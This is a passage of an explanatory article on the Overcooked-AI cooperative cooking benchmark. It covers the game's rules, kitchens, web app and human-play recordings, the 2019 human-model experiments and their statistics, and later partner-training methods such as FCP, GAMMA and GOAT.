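# Overcooked-AI: the cooperative cooking game, its web app and its recordings of human play

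## The game, the web app and the recorded play

Overcooked-AI is a simplified, open-source version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share one kitchen and one score. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced it in 2019 to test how well AI agents work with people. A web app, overcooked-demo, lets people play the game in a browser with each other or with trained agents, and CHAI also published recordings of people playing together. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) count more than 700 papers that use Overcooked to study zero-shot coordination, which is an agent's ability to cooperate well with a partner it never met in training.

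### Why a cooperative game

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that chooses actions) learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In self-play, one form of this, the agent practises with copies of itself. By 2019, self-play and similar methods had produced agents that could compete with human experts at Go, Dota and StarCraft, despite practising against other agents rather than people. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) suspected that this training worked only because those games are competitive. They illustrated this with two small trees of payoffs, in which the agent chooses left or right first and the human chooses second.

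In the competitive tree, the agent wants a high payoff and the human wants the agent's payoff to be low. The agent goes right, expecting to get 3 if the human plays well. If the human mistakenly takes the other branch, the agent gets 7. In the cooperative tree, both players want a high payoff. The agent goes left because the human's best reply gives them both 8. If the human picks the wrong branch, both get 1, the lowest payoff in the tree. Planning on perfect play therefore exposes the agent to a loss when the human is a partner, whereas an opponent's mistake only helps it.

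Agents that train together can also settle on private conventions. Carroll and colleagues cite agents for the cooperative card game Hanabi that learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a player's newest card was playable. No person would guess that meaning, so a team that included a person would have trouble even if the person played sensibly.

Mixed teams of people and AI agents had already done well at Dota and Capture the Flag, which was some evidence to the contrary. Carroll and colleagues reply that the agents' individual skill may explain those results, since a very strong player can win for a team without coordinating much. They built their own game because they found no suitable one in which coordination was hard but reinforcement learning still worked.

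### The rules and the five kitchens

The kitchen is a small grid. In each timestep, each player takes one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, do nothing, or "interact". The effect of "interact" depends on the tile in front of the player. For example, a player holding an onion can set it down on a counter. The only objects are onions, dishes and soups, and dispensers supply unlimited onions and dishes.

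To make a soup, the players put three onions in a pot and let them cook for 20 timesteps. One player then scoops the soup into a dish and carries it to the serving area. Both players receive 20 points for each soup served, regardless of who did the work, and nothing else adds to the score. The test games in 2019 lasted 400 timesteps, so a score of 200 means the players served ten soups, or one every 40 timesteps on average. To do this they moved thirty onions and ten dishes, and in a kitchen with a single pot, that pot was cooking for half the game.

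The rules have changed slightly since 2019. According to the package page for *Overcooked-AI*, which CHAI publishes under the account name HumanCompatibleAI, a soup can have up to three ingredients, whereas the 2019 rules required exactly three onions. A newer option also makes a player press "interact" once more to start the cooking. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) describes this step, which is absent from the 2019 paper. One extra action per soup is a small difference, but it is reason enough to check which rules each study used before comparing their scores.

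A layout is one fixed kitchen map. The 2019 study used five, and most later work has used the same ones. Cramped Room is a tiny shared space where the players easily bump into each other, so the difficulty is mostly in moving around. Movement is also the challenge in Coordination Ring, where the players have to travel around a loop between the bottom left and top right corners. If one goes clockwise and the other counterclockwise, they meet head-on.

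In Forced Coordination, the players cannot collide because a counter divides the kitchen between them. The onions and dishes are on one side and the pots and serving area are on the other, so neither player can serve anything alone. In Counter Circuit, carrying onions to the pots means a long walk around a central counter. It is more efficient for one player to pass onions across the counter to the other, though this is not obvious at first.

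In Asymmetric Advantages, one player is better placed to fill pots and the other to deliver soup. Carroll and colleagues use a situation of this kind to illustrate the payoff argument. A finished soup stands near the human, who is also close to the dishes, while the agent faces a pot that still lacks an onion. Because of the map, the best plan is for the human to turn round and fetch the onion while the agent delivers the soup. The human naturally reaches for a dish instead. An agent that assumes perfect play predicts that the human will turn back, so it keeps walking toward its own dish dispenser. Both players are then fetching dishes for the same soup, and neither is filling the other pot.

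### The web app and its code

The current overcooked-demo is a web server built with Flask, a Python framework. The server computes the new state of the kitchen at each timestep, and JavaScript in the player's browser draws it. According to the README of *Overcooked Demo*, a researcher can swap in different graphics by writing three functions that handle the start of a game, each timestep and the end of the game.

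Researchers can also add their own trained agent by saving it as a file in the server's agents folder, and the server loads it as a player. If the agent needs special handling, researchers override one method in the game's code.

The web app pairs two people through a waiting room. The first opens the page, chooses keyboard control for both cooks, picks the settings and creates a game. The second clicks to join, and the server puts them in the oldest waiting game. The first player's settings apply, including whether to collect data and whether to use the newer cooking rule. For an experiment, the researcher can list a series of layouts in a configuration file, and each pair then plays through them without a break. One risk in online studies, according to the README, is that the server sometimes fails to detect in time that a participant has closed the browser tab, and may then pair a newcomer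 with someone who has already left.

In 2019 the game, the training code and the demo were in three separate repositories. A fourth, HumanCompatibleAI's *Overcooked Human-AI Experiment Demo* (2019), was for experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online tasks for pay. Trained agents could run in the browser at the time, and the old training repository, HumanCompatibleAI's *Human-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, has instructions for converting them into a format that JavaScript can load. A fork of *Overcooked Demo*, which its owner archived in January 2026, contains a later version of the app. This version runs on a server but still fetches the game and the training code from two other repositories each time somebody builds it.

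CHAI has since merged the game, the training code and the demo into one package with three modules. The old training repository is now marked as deprecated. It is still useful for reproducing the 2019 results, and it uses an older version of the game to do so.

Other groups have built on the app. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, by McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), presents two tools from Carnegie Mellon University: CoGrid, a library for building grid worlds with several agents, and the Multi-User Gymnasium (MUG), which turns these worlds into browser experiments. They write that CHAI's interactive demo "laid the groundwork" for MUG. Their demonstration rebuilds Cramped Room in CoGrid and shows it to participants with CHAI's original graphics.

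They criticize the original app because it works only with Overcooked-AI, has no built-in support for instructions, surveys and the other parts of a full experiment, and does nothing about network delay. The game cannot advance until the players' key presses have reached the server, and the new state then has to travel back. MUG can instead run a copy of the game in each player's browser. Each copy predicts that the other player will repeat their last action. If the real action is different, the copy rewinds to the last confirmed state and replays the timesteps since then.

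CoGrid also differs from the original Overcooked-AI in speed, which matters more for training than for play. McDonald and Gonzalez measured about 3,400 timesteps per second for the original and 5.6 million for CoGrid on a graphics card with 1,024 kitchens running in parallel. CoGrid's browser version runs at about 450 timesteps per second, which is still fast enough for a person at a keyboard. CoGrid's documentation describes another kitchen in which orders arrive at random and expire, as they do in the commercial game.

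### The recordings

Carroll and colleagues needed examples of human play to build a model of a human player, so they recruited people on Mechanical Turk to play with each other through a web interface. The record of one game, called a trajectory, lists the state of the kitchen, each player's action and the reward at every timestep. The games ran for about 1,200 timesteps, three times the length of the later test games.

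The team discarded games that ended early and games that scored below a cutoff, set at roughly what one person could have achieved alone. In Cramped Room the cutoff was 220 points, or eleven soups. The 160-point cutoff in Forced Coordination must have been based on something else, because a person alone scores nothing there. After these exclusions, 76 games remained. The table gives the 2019 figures next to Zhang and colleagues' 2026 count of the public release.

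| Layout | Minimum score to stay in (2019) | Games kept (2019) | Trials in the release (2026 count) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 220 | 16 | 19 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 280 | 17 | 19 |
| Coordination Ring | 150 | 16 | 18 |
| Forced Coordination | 160 | 12 | 12 |
| Counter Circuit | 180 | 15 | 18 |
| All five | | 76 | 86 |

The two counts differ by ten games, and neither paper explains why. Zhang and colleagues list 63 trials for training and 23 for testing, and say they processed the data in the same way as *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), but that paper only repeats the 2019 figures. One guess is that the release contains some games that the 2019 filter removed. Both counts give 12 for Forced Coordination, which neither supports this guess nor rules it out. It would help if studies that use the release stated how many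 games they loaded.

CHAI distributes the recordings with the code as pickled dataframes, which are tables saved in Python's own file format. The raw files total more than 100 megabytes, which is unwieldy for a code repository, and CHAI keeps them in a separate online folder. The README from HumanCompatibleAI mentions both human-human and human-AI games, while the older text on the package page mentions only human-human games. The README does not list which human-AI games the release includes or mention a later round of collection.

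In 2019, sixty more Mechanical Turk workers each played all five layouts with one kind of AI agent, for 400 timesteps per game. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 of these games before their main analysis. In some, the human never moved or the game stopped early. In many others, the participants made little attempt to cook and mostly watched the agent or got in its way. The team hypothesizes that these participants, who knew their partner was an AI, were testing where it would fail.

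Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) later used the same tools to collect games on Mechanical Turk for *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*. They used four new layouts and kept 118 games after removing pairs who did not seem engaged. This set is larger than the original, with about 30 games per layout, but it has no games in the five kitchens that most studies use.

The data for those five layouts are thin. The 76 games of 1,200 timesteps each total about 91,000 timesteps, but successive moments in a game are nearly identical, so the number of independent pairs matters more. No layout has more than 17 games in the 2019 count. If the same pairs played several layouts, as the procedure suggests, the whole set may come from only a few dozen people. Carroll and colleagues split the games in half, one half for a model to train with and the other for a model to test against, which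 leaves about six games per model in Forced Coordination.

The filter narrows the range further by removing the weakest games. This makes sense for anyone who wants a competent model of a human player, and some of the discarded games were probably careless rather than unskilled. But it also removes the games in which beginners and badly matched pairs did worst, and an AI agent would meet such partners in practice. Later users have narrowed the data further. *VS-Bench* (2025), a test suite for AI models that work from images and text, draws on the training part of the release and limits "stay" actions to 10% of its examples, which suggests that people in the recordings stood still fairly often.

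The people in the recordings always played the layouts in the same order, and so did the participants who later played with the agents. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2019), the conference that accepted the paper, the third reviewer asked whether the order had been random and warned of learning effects from one layout to the next. The concern is fair because players reach the last kitchen after practising in four others, so a difference between an early and a late layout could reflect the map, the practice or both.

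McDonald and Gonzalez provide some evidence that practice improves scores. In their study, 18 pairs of people played 20 rounds of Cramped Room, and their scores rose steadily. Because the pairs played only one kitchen, the study doesn't show how much of the improvement carries over to another, but it makes it hard to assume that none does.

A fixed order of layouts does less harm to comparisons within a layout, because everyone reaches it with the same experience. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023), a later study with 130 students, kept one order for that reason and did not compare scores across layouts. The 2019 comparison between kinds of agent is safe for the same reason. The order does affect any claim that people find one layout harder than another. It also affects the human models, because those for the later layouts learned from more practised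 players. The two-person demonstration in the Multi-User Gymnasium documentation avoids the problem by giving each pair a tutorial and then a single layout, drawn at random from the five.

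## The 2019 experiments: AI partners trained with and without a human model

Carroll and colleagues tested whether an agent cooperates better with people after practising with a model of a person. They needed two such models for each kitchen, one for the agent to practise with and another to stand in for a person in the tests. If they had used the same model for both, the agent would have been tested with the partner it had practised with.

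### Two models of a human player

The team randomly split each layout's recordings in half and divided every game into two single-player records, which gave about 36,000 timesteps of individual play per layout. They used these records to build players by behavior cloning, a form of supervised learning. A neural network takes the state of the kitchen at one timestep and outputs a probability for each of the six actions. Training adjusts the network to give high probabilities to the actions people took.

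Training minimizes cross-entropy loss. At each timestep, this is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the person's action. The loss is 0.69 if the network gave that action a 50% chance and 4.6 if it gave it a 1% chance, so confident mistakes increase the loss the most.

The network is small, with two layers of 64 units. Because there were so few games to learn from, the team described each state with 64 hand-made features instead of the whole map. Some features give the positions of the other player, the nearest onion, the dispensers and the serving area relative to the player. Pots have separate entries for each stage, from empty to ready. Other features give the player's own position, the direction it faces and whether it stands next to an empty counter. No feature records earlier timesteps, so the model assigns the same probabilities to its actions in a given state,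 whatever its partner did earlier.

The team built BC, the model for training, from one half of the games and H_Proxy, the human proxy for testing, from the other half. They used 85% of each half to train the network and 15% to check it. In preliminary experiments, they also tried generative adversarial imitation learning, in which a second network is trained to distinguish the imitator's play from real play, but it gave worse models.

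The models sometimes got stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into each other, so the team added a hand-written rule that makes a model take a random action after three timesteps in the same position. As far as they could tell, the rule changed little else about how the models played.

The team trained five BC models and five H_Proxy models for each layout, then picked one of each so that H_Proxy scored slightly higher than BC. They reasoned that a cloned model usually plays a little worse than the people it copies, so H_Proxy, which stands in for a person, should play a little better than the BC model used in training. This is sensible, but it means that the simulated "human" in each layout is one hand-picked network.

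When paired with copies of themselves, most of the models scored about as well as an average person in Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, but clearly worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

### The agents

The self-play (SP) agent learned with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that changes an agent's policy in small steps. Unlike the human models, it received the complete state of the kitchen, as a stack of 20 grids. A new agent would almost never deliver a soup by accident, so the team also gave small rewards for useful steps such as putting an onion in a pot. These extra rewards shrank to zero during training.

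Population-based training (PBT) used three agents, which also learned with PPO. In each round, every possible pair trained together. The team then replaced the worst agent with a copy of a better one, randomly raising or lowering some of the copy's training settings by a quarter. An agent trained with several partners might cope better with an unfamiliar one, though the variety was modest because there were only three agents, all with the same network design.

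Carroll and colleagues trained PPO_BC, the agent that used human data, with BC as the other player. They treated BC's moves as part of the environment, like the cooking time of a soup. This turns the two-player game into a one-player game, and PPO can learn the best way to play it.

When the agent trained with BC from the start, it often never learned to cook, because BC could already make soup and the agent could collect points while doing very little. The team therefore started training in self-play and brought in the human model gradually. In Cramped Room, for example, the agent played only with itself for the first 500,000 timesteps. The share of play with BC then rose steadily, and from 3 million timesteps on, BC was the only partner. Forced Coordination didn't need this schedule because the agent can't score there without doing some of the work.

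| Agent | Partner in training | Human recordings behind it | Played with real people in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP | Copies of itself | None | Yes |
| PBT | Two other agents | None | Yes |
| BC (imitation) | None | First half | No |
| PPO_BC | Itself, then BC | First half | Yes |
| "Gold standard" | Itself, then H_Proxy | Second half | No |

The "gold standard" agent was trained with the same model it was paired with in the test. Its score estimates how well an agent could do with that partner given perfect knowledge of it.

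### Results with the simulated human

Each agent played 400-timestep games with H_Proxy, and Carroll and colleagues averaged the scores over 100 games. They trained each reinforcement learning agent with five random seeds. They also swapped the starting positions, which matters most in kitchens where the two sides differ.

SP and PBT agents scored very well when paired with agents of the same type. When paired with H_Proxy, their scores fell so far that they struggled to match BC, which only imitates people. PPO_BC scored higher than SP and PBT with H_Proxy and came closer to the gold standard. BC usually scored between PPO_BC and the other two.

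The gold standard helps to separate the part of this drop caused by H_Proxy's weak play from the part caused by the agents. It was lower than the self-play scores, so H_Proxy lowered its partners' scores. But the SP and PBT agents scored well below the gold standard with the same partner, and that further loss comes from the agents.

The result is weaker as evidence about people. BC and H_Proxy have the same network design, features and rule for getting unstuck, and they learned from the same pool of players. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that BC is very probably closer to H_Proxy than to a real person, which favors PPO_BC. The error bars don't capture this problem because they show how much scores vary between training seeds while the simulated human stays the same.

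### Planning with the right and the wrong model

The team ran a second comparison without reinforcement learning. They wrote a planner that searches for a nearly optimal plan for both cooks, looking three deliveries ahead. It replans after each timestep based on what its partner actually did. The search took so much computation that they could use only two layouts, and they ran games of 100 timesteps and multiplied the scores by four.

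Two copies of the planner outscored the self-play agents. Paired with H_Proxy, the planner scored far below a planner given a perfect model of H_Proxy. Much of the gap seemed to come from timing, because the planner assumed its partner would move as efficiently as possible, and people move much more slowly.

A planner that used BC as its model of the partner often got stuck in a loop with H_Proxy for the rest of the game, and the pair scored little or nothing, even though this planner should have closed part of the gap. The loops arose because the team had removed all randomness to keep the search manageable, so each human model always took its most probable action. When two players without randomness return to an earlier state, they repeat the same moves indefinitely.

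This makes the planning test hard to use as support for approximate human models. An exact model helped a great deal, but a roughly right one was sometimes disastrous. The loops may be due as much to the missing randomness as to BC's errors. Carroll and colleagues say in their abstract that planning gave the same conclusion only when the planner had the exact model of its partner.

### Results with real people

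In the user study, 60 participants aged 20 to 59 each played all five layouts with one of three AI partners (SP, PBT or PPO_BC).

PPO_BC scored higher than both other agents in three layouts and about the same as the better of them in the other two. In some layouts, a person paired with PPO_BC outscored the average pair of people. This comparison is slightly unfair to the human pairs because their scores come from the first 400 timesteps of a longer game, so they had no reason to hurry to deliver a last soup by then. Carroll and colleagues expect the effect to be small.

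They also infer that PPO_BC would beat BC as a partner for people, since an imitator rarely outperforms the players it copies. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by pairing BC with people.

The main statistical test was an analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups with the variation within them. The type of agent significantly affected the score (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). In follow-up comparisons, PPO_BC scored higher than SP (p = .01) and PBT (p < .01).

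These figures leave out the 41 mostly uncooperative games: 15 with PBT, 11 with SP and 15 with PPO_BC. When Carroll and colleagues put them back, PPO_BC still beat PBT (p < .01), but its advantage over SP was no longer significant at the .05 level (p = .06).

The appendix gives the overall result of this second analysis as F(2,250) = 4.10 with p < .01, but these two numbers cannot both be right. When three groups are compared, p equals (1 + 2F/d) raised to the power −d/2, where d is the second number in the brackets. Here that is 1.0328 to the power −125, or about .018, so the effect would still pass the .05 threshold but not the .01 one. The same formula gives about .002 for the main test, which agrees with the published p < .01.

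The p-values are also probably too small, because the test counted each game as a separate observation. The second number in the brackets reflects the number of observations, and 60 people counted once each could not yield a figure like 224. One person's five games are not independent, because a skilled player raises the score in all five, always with the same agent. The p-value for the comparison with SP is already close to the threshold for significance.

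The user study and the simulation also tested different versions of the agents, because the team found better training settings after finishing both and reran only the simulation. PPO_BC's advantage was smaller with people than with H_Proxy, and the older settings in the user study could explain some of that difference.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that results differed between layouts depending on how well each part of the training worked. In Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, BC modeled human play well, reinforcement learning went well, and PPO_BC came out ahead. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, BC was a very poor model, so PPO_BC had trained with a partner unlike the one it was tested with. In Asymmetric Advantages, the result depended on the starting position. In one of the two, reinforcement learning worked badly and PPO_BC left most of the hard work to its partner.

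The team also tested how well each model predicted people's actions in the games with AI agents. BC and H_Proxy did fairly well, while SP and PBT did poorly. To avoid numerical problems, the team treated any probability below 0.001 as 0.001. This helped SP and PBT most, because they were most often confident and wrong, but their predictions were still worse. The result fits the team's explanation of the scores, which is that an SP agent has learned to play with someone like itself and people play differently.

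### How the agents behaved

The failures with people were often easy to see. In Asymmetric Advantages, the SP agents had learned to use only the top pot, but people use both. An SP agent would wait for the human to deliver a soup from the top pot while the human was busy filling the bottom one. PPO_BC used either pot, depending on the situation.

In Coordination Ring, SP and PBT agents usually relied on players moving around the ring in a particular direction for each part of the task. People have no such preference, so they collided with the agents, and the collisions continued until the human gave way. PPO_BC was more flexible. When carrying onions to the pots, it tended to adapt to the route the person had chosen, but when carrying a dish to fetch a soup, it took the shorter path even if a person was standing there.

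People also adapted to the agents. In Cramped Room, SP and PBT agents kept to one route to the serving area after picking up a soup, even when a person in the top right corner was blocking it and another route was open. People noticed this and learned to keep out of the way. Carroll and colleagues guess that such adaptation is why the gap between agents was smaller with people than in simulation. A person can learn an SP agent's odd habits during the game and recover some of the lost points, but H_Proxy cannot. People also have less to learn about PPO_BC.

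PPO_BC could not learn from its training that people adapt to their partners during a game. BC responds only to the current state, so it is as likely to block the agent's path in the last minute of a game as in the first. Suppose that an agent could score more by sticking to a fast route until its partner learned to leave it clear. A person might learn this after some early collisions, but BC never would, so training steers the agent away from such a strategy.

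BC is also an unreliable training partner in situations that rarely or never came up in the recordings, where its choices are close to guesswork. It learned from roughly 15,000 timesteps of individual play per layout, but PPO_BC then played with it for millions of timesteps. In that time PPO_BC can reach these situations and learn to exploit BC's choices. One remedy Carroll and colleagues propose is to periodically collect new games between people and the current agent and retrain the human model on them.

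### The reviews

The three NeurIPS reviewers liked the question and the new environment, and the first gave the paper very high marks. The other two questioned the statistics and how new the idea was.

The second reviewer of Carroll and colleagues' paper pointed out that the error bars overlapped in all but two kitchens, and asked whether the statistical test distinguished between kitchens. The published test gives one result for all five, so it supports the claim that PPO_BC is better on average but provides little evidence about any one layout. The reviewer also wanted larger user studies in more varied environments, and a way to predict when a human model would justify the effort of collecting data. The reviewer considered it unsurprising in theory that training with an accurate model of the partner beats training with the wrong partner.

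The third reviewer had a similar doubt about novelty. Researchers in human-robot interaction had long built robots that expect people to make mistakes, and the human model here was basic. In the published version, Carroll and colleagues concede that this field "has already embraced our main point". They claim to be the first to examine the assumption of an optimal human in deep reinforcement learning, where self-play was producing the most impressive results. The third reviewer accepted this distinction after reading their reply, and according to the meta-review, all the reviewers were content with the response.

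The third reviewer also objected that BC is an inappropriate baseline, because a good partner should complement a person instead of acting like one. That seems a good reason to include it, since copying people is the simplest use of the recordings and PPO_BC improves on it in simulation.

For the reply, the team also ran an experiment with a noisily optimal human model, a standard assumption in earlier work. Such a model usually takes the best action but sometimes makes a mistake, and it needs no recordings of people. The third reviewer welcomed the comparison, but the published paper and its appendices don't include it. The team also considered whether BC helps only because it exposes the agent to more varied situations, and thought this unlikely.

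## Later studies: do AI partners need recordings of people?

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse, McKee and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether varied practice partners could replace human data. They trained an agent with many simulated partners and no recordings of people. When paired with real people, this agent outscored one trained with the method from the first study in 2019.

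### Fictitious co-play

The method, fictitious co-play (FCP), has two stages. In the first, 32 agents learn the game through self-play, each starting from a different random network. Because they train separately, they can settle on different habits, such as going clockwise or counterclockwise around Coordination Ring. The team keeps three saved copies of each agent: one from before training, one from when it reached half its final score, and one from the end. This gives 96 partners with a wide range of skill. In the second stage, a new agent trains with partners drawn at random from this pool. The partners have stopped learning, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

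FCP needed the weaker copies to perform well. In games of 540 timesteps with a human proxy, it delivered 10.6 soups on average, against 4.7 for a version that had practised only with fully trained partners. The size of the pool mattered less. FCP delivered 8.4 soups when the pool came from 4 agents, 9.1 with 8 and 10.6 with 32, and larger pools added little.

For the human study, Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each played 20 one-minute games, four in each of the five kitchens, with changing partners. Participants earned a bonus of 10 cents per soup. The average bonus was $6.74, or about 3.4 soups per game across all the agents.

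FCP delivered significantly more soups with people than the human-data agent did (t(1707) = 7.8, p < .001). It also beat self-play and a population of 32 agents that had trained together. The human-data agent beat self-play, as in 2019. Unlike the 2019 test, the analysis accounted for differences in skill between participants. People preferred FCP to the human-data agent, but the difference was barely significant (p = .047).

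The human-data agent in this study relied on new recordings rather than CHAI's. DeepMind rebuilt the game with tomatoes in place of onions and recorded five games of 1,200 timesteps in each layout. Half of this data was used to train the agent's practice partner and half to train the human proxy. In their appendix, Strouse and colleagues compare 12,000 timesteps per layout with 18,000 in 2019, but the first figure seems to count the data before the split. Their training settings imply that the practice partner learned from about 30,000 examples in total, or 6,000 per layout, a third of the 2019 amount.

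The team reports that its cloned players were about as good as the 2019 ones, doing better in three kitchens and worse in two. Even so, the agent that FCP beat relied on recordings of only two or three games per kitchen. The result is good evidence that variety can replace a small set of recordings, but weaker evidence that recordings add nothing. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, and warn that FCP may produce poor partners in tasks where the score poorly reflects how people approach the work.

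### Getting more out of human data

Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), at Berkeley, thought the problem was that the 2019 method learned too little from its recordings. A behavior-cloned network normally starts with random weights, so it has to learn even the basics of cooking from scarce human data. But people play closer to perfectly than to randomly, so in *Optimal Behavior Prior* the researchers started with the weights of a self-play agent that could already cook. The human data then only had to teach the network how people fall short of perfect play.

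They tested this in kitchens that the models had never seen, and gave the models the full map instead of hand-made features. Ordinary behavior cloning never delivered a soup. The version with the better start scored much closer to the player it was copying, though the two predicted that player's actions about equally well. People wait in 40% to 65% of timesteps, so the ordinary model had kept its errors down by predicting "wait" too often. Agents that trained with the improved models then scored highest in almost all the test kitchens, sometimes by slim margins.

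No people took part in these tests, however. A simulated human produced the training games and served as the test partner. It was a planner that waits half the time, a rate Yang and colleagues set using the games that Knott and colleagues had recorded in 2021. The planner plays sensibly between pauses, so it is an easy case for a method that assumes sensible play, and people with stranger habits might be harder to model. Yang and colleagues argue that human data is essential when the details of people's mistakes matter. But they accept that self-play works well in Overcooked-AI when no good human model is available, because people's main weakness in the game is slowness.

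Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, tried to create human-like partners without recordings. They assumed that people have preferences the score doesn't capture, such as liking one job more than another, and trained simulated partners with rewards altered to reflect such preferences. The drawback is that someone has to decide which preferences to include.

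FCP and PPO_BC both need a simulator in which an agent can practise for millions of timesteps. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) instead uses offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from stored games. The agent estimates how many points each action will eventually bring, and the paper's variant of the method lowers the estimates for actions that the recordings don't contain.

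Such an agent can combine pieces of different games. In one game, a player might change their mind and leave a plate on the counter. In another, a player might pick up a nearby plate to serve a soup. The agent can infer from these that leaving a plate near someone is likely to get them to serve. The trained agent used this tactic with a person, although nobody in the recordings had.

Hong and colleagues made their own recordings. For the first experiment they collected 20 ordinary games of 1,200 timesteps, plus 5 in which one player also had the task of moving ingredients onto counters, which the other player didn't know about. They then tested the agent with ten people, under the normal rules and with new bonuses, such as double points for tomato soup. It outscored behavior cloning and FCP.

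For the second experiment, the team recorded 20 more games in each of two kitchens. The best agent in this experiment inferred its partner's current strategy from recent moves. It would block the way to the onions until the person went for tomatoes, then return to its own work. When the partner was a script that always fetched onions, all the agents scored about the same, so the best agent's advantage came from changing what people did. The team also points out that scores rose between the first and last 100 timesteps of a game, but this is less convincing because every game starts with empty pots and the first soup always takes time.

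Ten people is a small sample. Still, the study shows a use for recordings that FCP can't replace, because FCP needs a simulator.

### GAMMA: sampling partners from a space of styles

By 2024, researchers had mostly compared new methods with PPO_BC in the original kitchens. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* compared the simulated and human-data approaches in tests with people, and combined them in a method called GAMMA (Generative Agent Modeling for Multi-agent Adaptation).

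GAMMA starts with a collection of complete games, which can come from people or from simulated agents. A variational autoencoder, made of two connected neural networks, learns from these games. The encoder reads a game and summarizes how one player behaved as a vector of 16 numbers, z. The decoder takes z and the game so far, and gives a probability for each action the player might take next. Training maximizes

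E[Σ log p(action | z, game so far)] − β · KL(q(z | game) ‖ N(0, I)).

The first term is high when the decoder p gives high probability to the actions the player took. The second is a penalty, weighted by β, that grows as the encoder's output q moves away from a standard normal distribution. The penalty keeps the vectors close together, so a randomly drawn z should also give a plausible player, often a blend of styles from the data.

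A new agent then trains with these players by reinforcement learning, and each game uses a freshly drawn z. Unlike the 2019 human model, which was one fixed player that used only the current state, GAMMA's decoder produces a different player each game and takes earlier moves into account.

A small amount of human data can steer the sampling towards partners that resemble people. The team encodes the human games, averages the resulting vectors and draws new partners from around that average. It also trains the decoder a little further on the human games. Most of the variety still comes from the simulated games.

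The study involved 80 people and two kitchens. The team used CHAI's recordings for Counter Circuit. The other kitchen, Multi-Strategy Counter, has a similar map but allows both onion and tomato soup, and a wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. The team recorded 38 games of about 400 timesteps each for this kitchen.

Two of the older methods are related to FCP. Maximum Entropy Population (MEP) rewards the simulated partners for behaving differently from one another. CoMeDi looks for partners that score badly together, which suggests that they follow different conventions. The table gives average scores with people in one-minute games.

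| Agent | Source of its practice partners | Counter Circuit | Multi-Strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCP | Simulated agents | 26 | 34 |
| CoMeDi | Simulated agents | 57 | 27 |
| MEP | Simulated agents | 76 | 64 |
| PPO_BC | Human recordings | 54 | 85 |
| GAMMA on FCP's agents | Simulated agents | 58 | 65 |
| GAMMA on CoMeDi's agents | Simulated agents | 72 | 35 |
| GAMMA on MEP's agents | Simulated agents | 81 | 88 |
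| GAMMA on human games | Human recordings | 60 | 78 |
| GAMMA, human-steered | MEP's agents and human recordings | 91 | 93 |

PPO_BC beat FCP in both kitchens, reversing the 2021 result. In Multi-Strategy Counter, PPO_BC was the best of the older methods by a wide margin. A plausible reason is that the recordings contain the recipes and routines people choose, while a simulated population may miss some. For example, CoMeDi's partners never learned to use tomatoes, and GAMMA couldn't learn that strategy from their games.

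The reversal doesn't cleanly refute FCP, though, because this version drew its partners from 8 self-play agents instead of 32 and trained the final agent for 100 million timesteps instead of a billion. In DeepMind's own tests, cutting the pool to 8 agents lowered the score by only about 1.5 soups from 10.6, so pool size alone probably doesn't explain such low scores. PPO_BC also had more human data this time, since CHAI's set has 15 games in Counter Circuit, three times as many as DeepMind recorded there.

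The human-steered version of GAMMA scored highest in both kitchens. The team writes that it beat the strongest earlier methods by 60% in Counter Circuit and 43% in Multi-Strategy Counter, but their table of scores shows leads of about 20% over MEP in the first kitchen and 9% over PPO_BC in the second. The 9% lead was not statistically significant (p = .43). The 60% figure matches GAMMA's lead over CoMeDi, which was not the strongest earlier method.

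Comparing the human-steered version with GAMMA trained on MEP's agents alone best shows what the recordings added. The steered version scored 91 rather than 81 in Counter Circuit, and 93 rather than 88 in Multi-Strategy Counter. The team did not publish a test of these differences, but the standard errors suggest that the first is probably real and the second could easily be chance. Human data seems to have helped, though GAMMA achieved most of its score without it.

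### An adversary that chooses the partners

A follow-up from the same group, *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025), again trained its agent without human data. It kept GAMMA's space of partner styles, learned from MEP's simulated games. GAMMA drew partners from that space at random, but the new method, GOAT, uses a second network to search it for partners that the agent handles badly.

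GOAT's adversary searches for partners that maximize regret, which is the score a partner gets with a copy of itself minus the score it gets with the agent. High regret means that the partner can cook but the agent has not learned to work with it. Searching for the lowest score instead would favor partners that do nothing, and in one test of that approach, the adversary found a partner that stood in a corner. A partner that never cooks has zero regret, because it scores zero both with its copy and with the agent. The adversary can't alter the decoder, so it can't invent partners that deliberately sabotage the game.

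Forty people each played with GOAT and five other agents. GOAT beat the agent trained with human data in both kitchens, including Multi-Strategy Counter, where human data had looked most useful a year earlier. GOAT also scored 38% higher than the previous best method in that kitchen. In Counter Circuit, it was level with MEP and with GAMMA trained on MEP's agents. Chaudhary and colleagues did not test the human-steered version of GAMMA, the strongest method that uses human recordings.

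The averages are more informative than the significance tests. One of the p-values is about 10^−181, far too small for 40 people playing one game with each agent. The test probably treated units smaller than a game, such as single timesteps, as separate data points. Some of the p-values in the 2024 study look too small for the same reason.

### Training across kitchens

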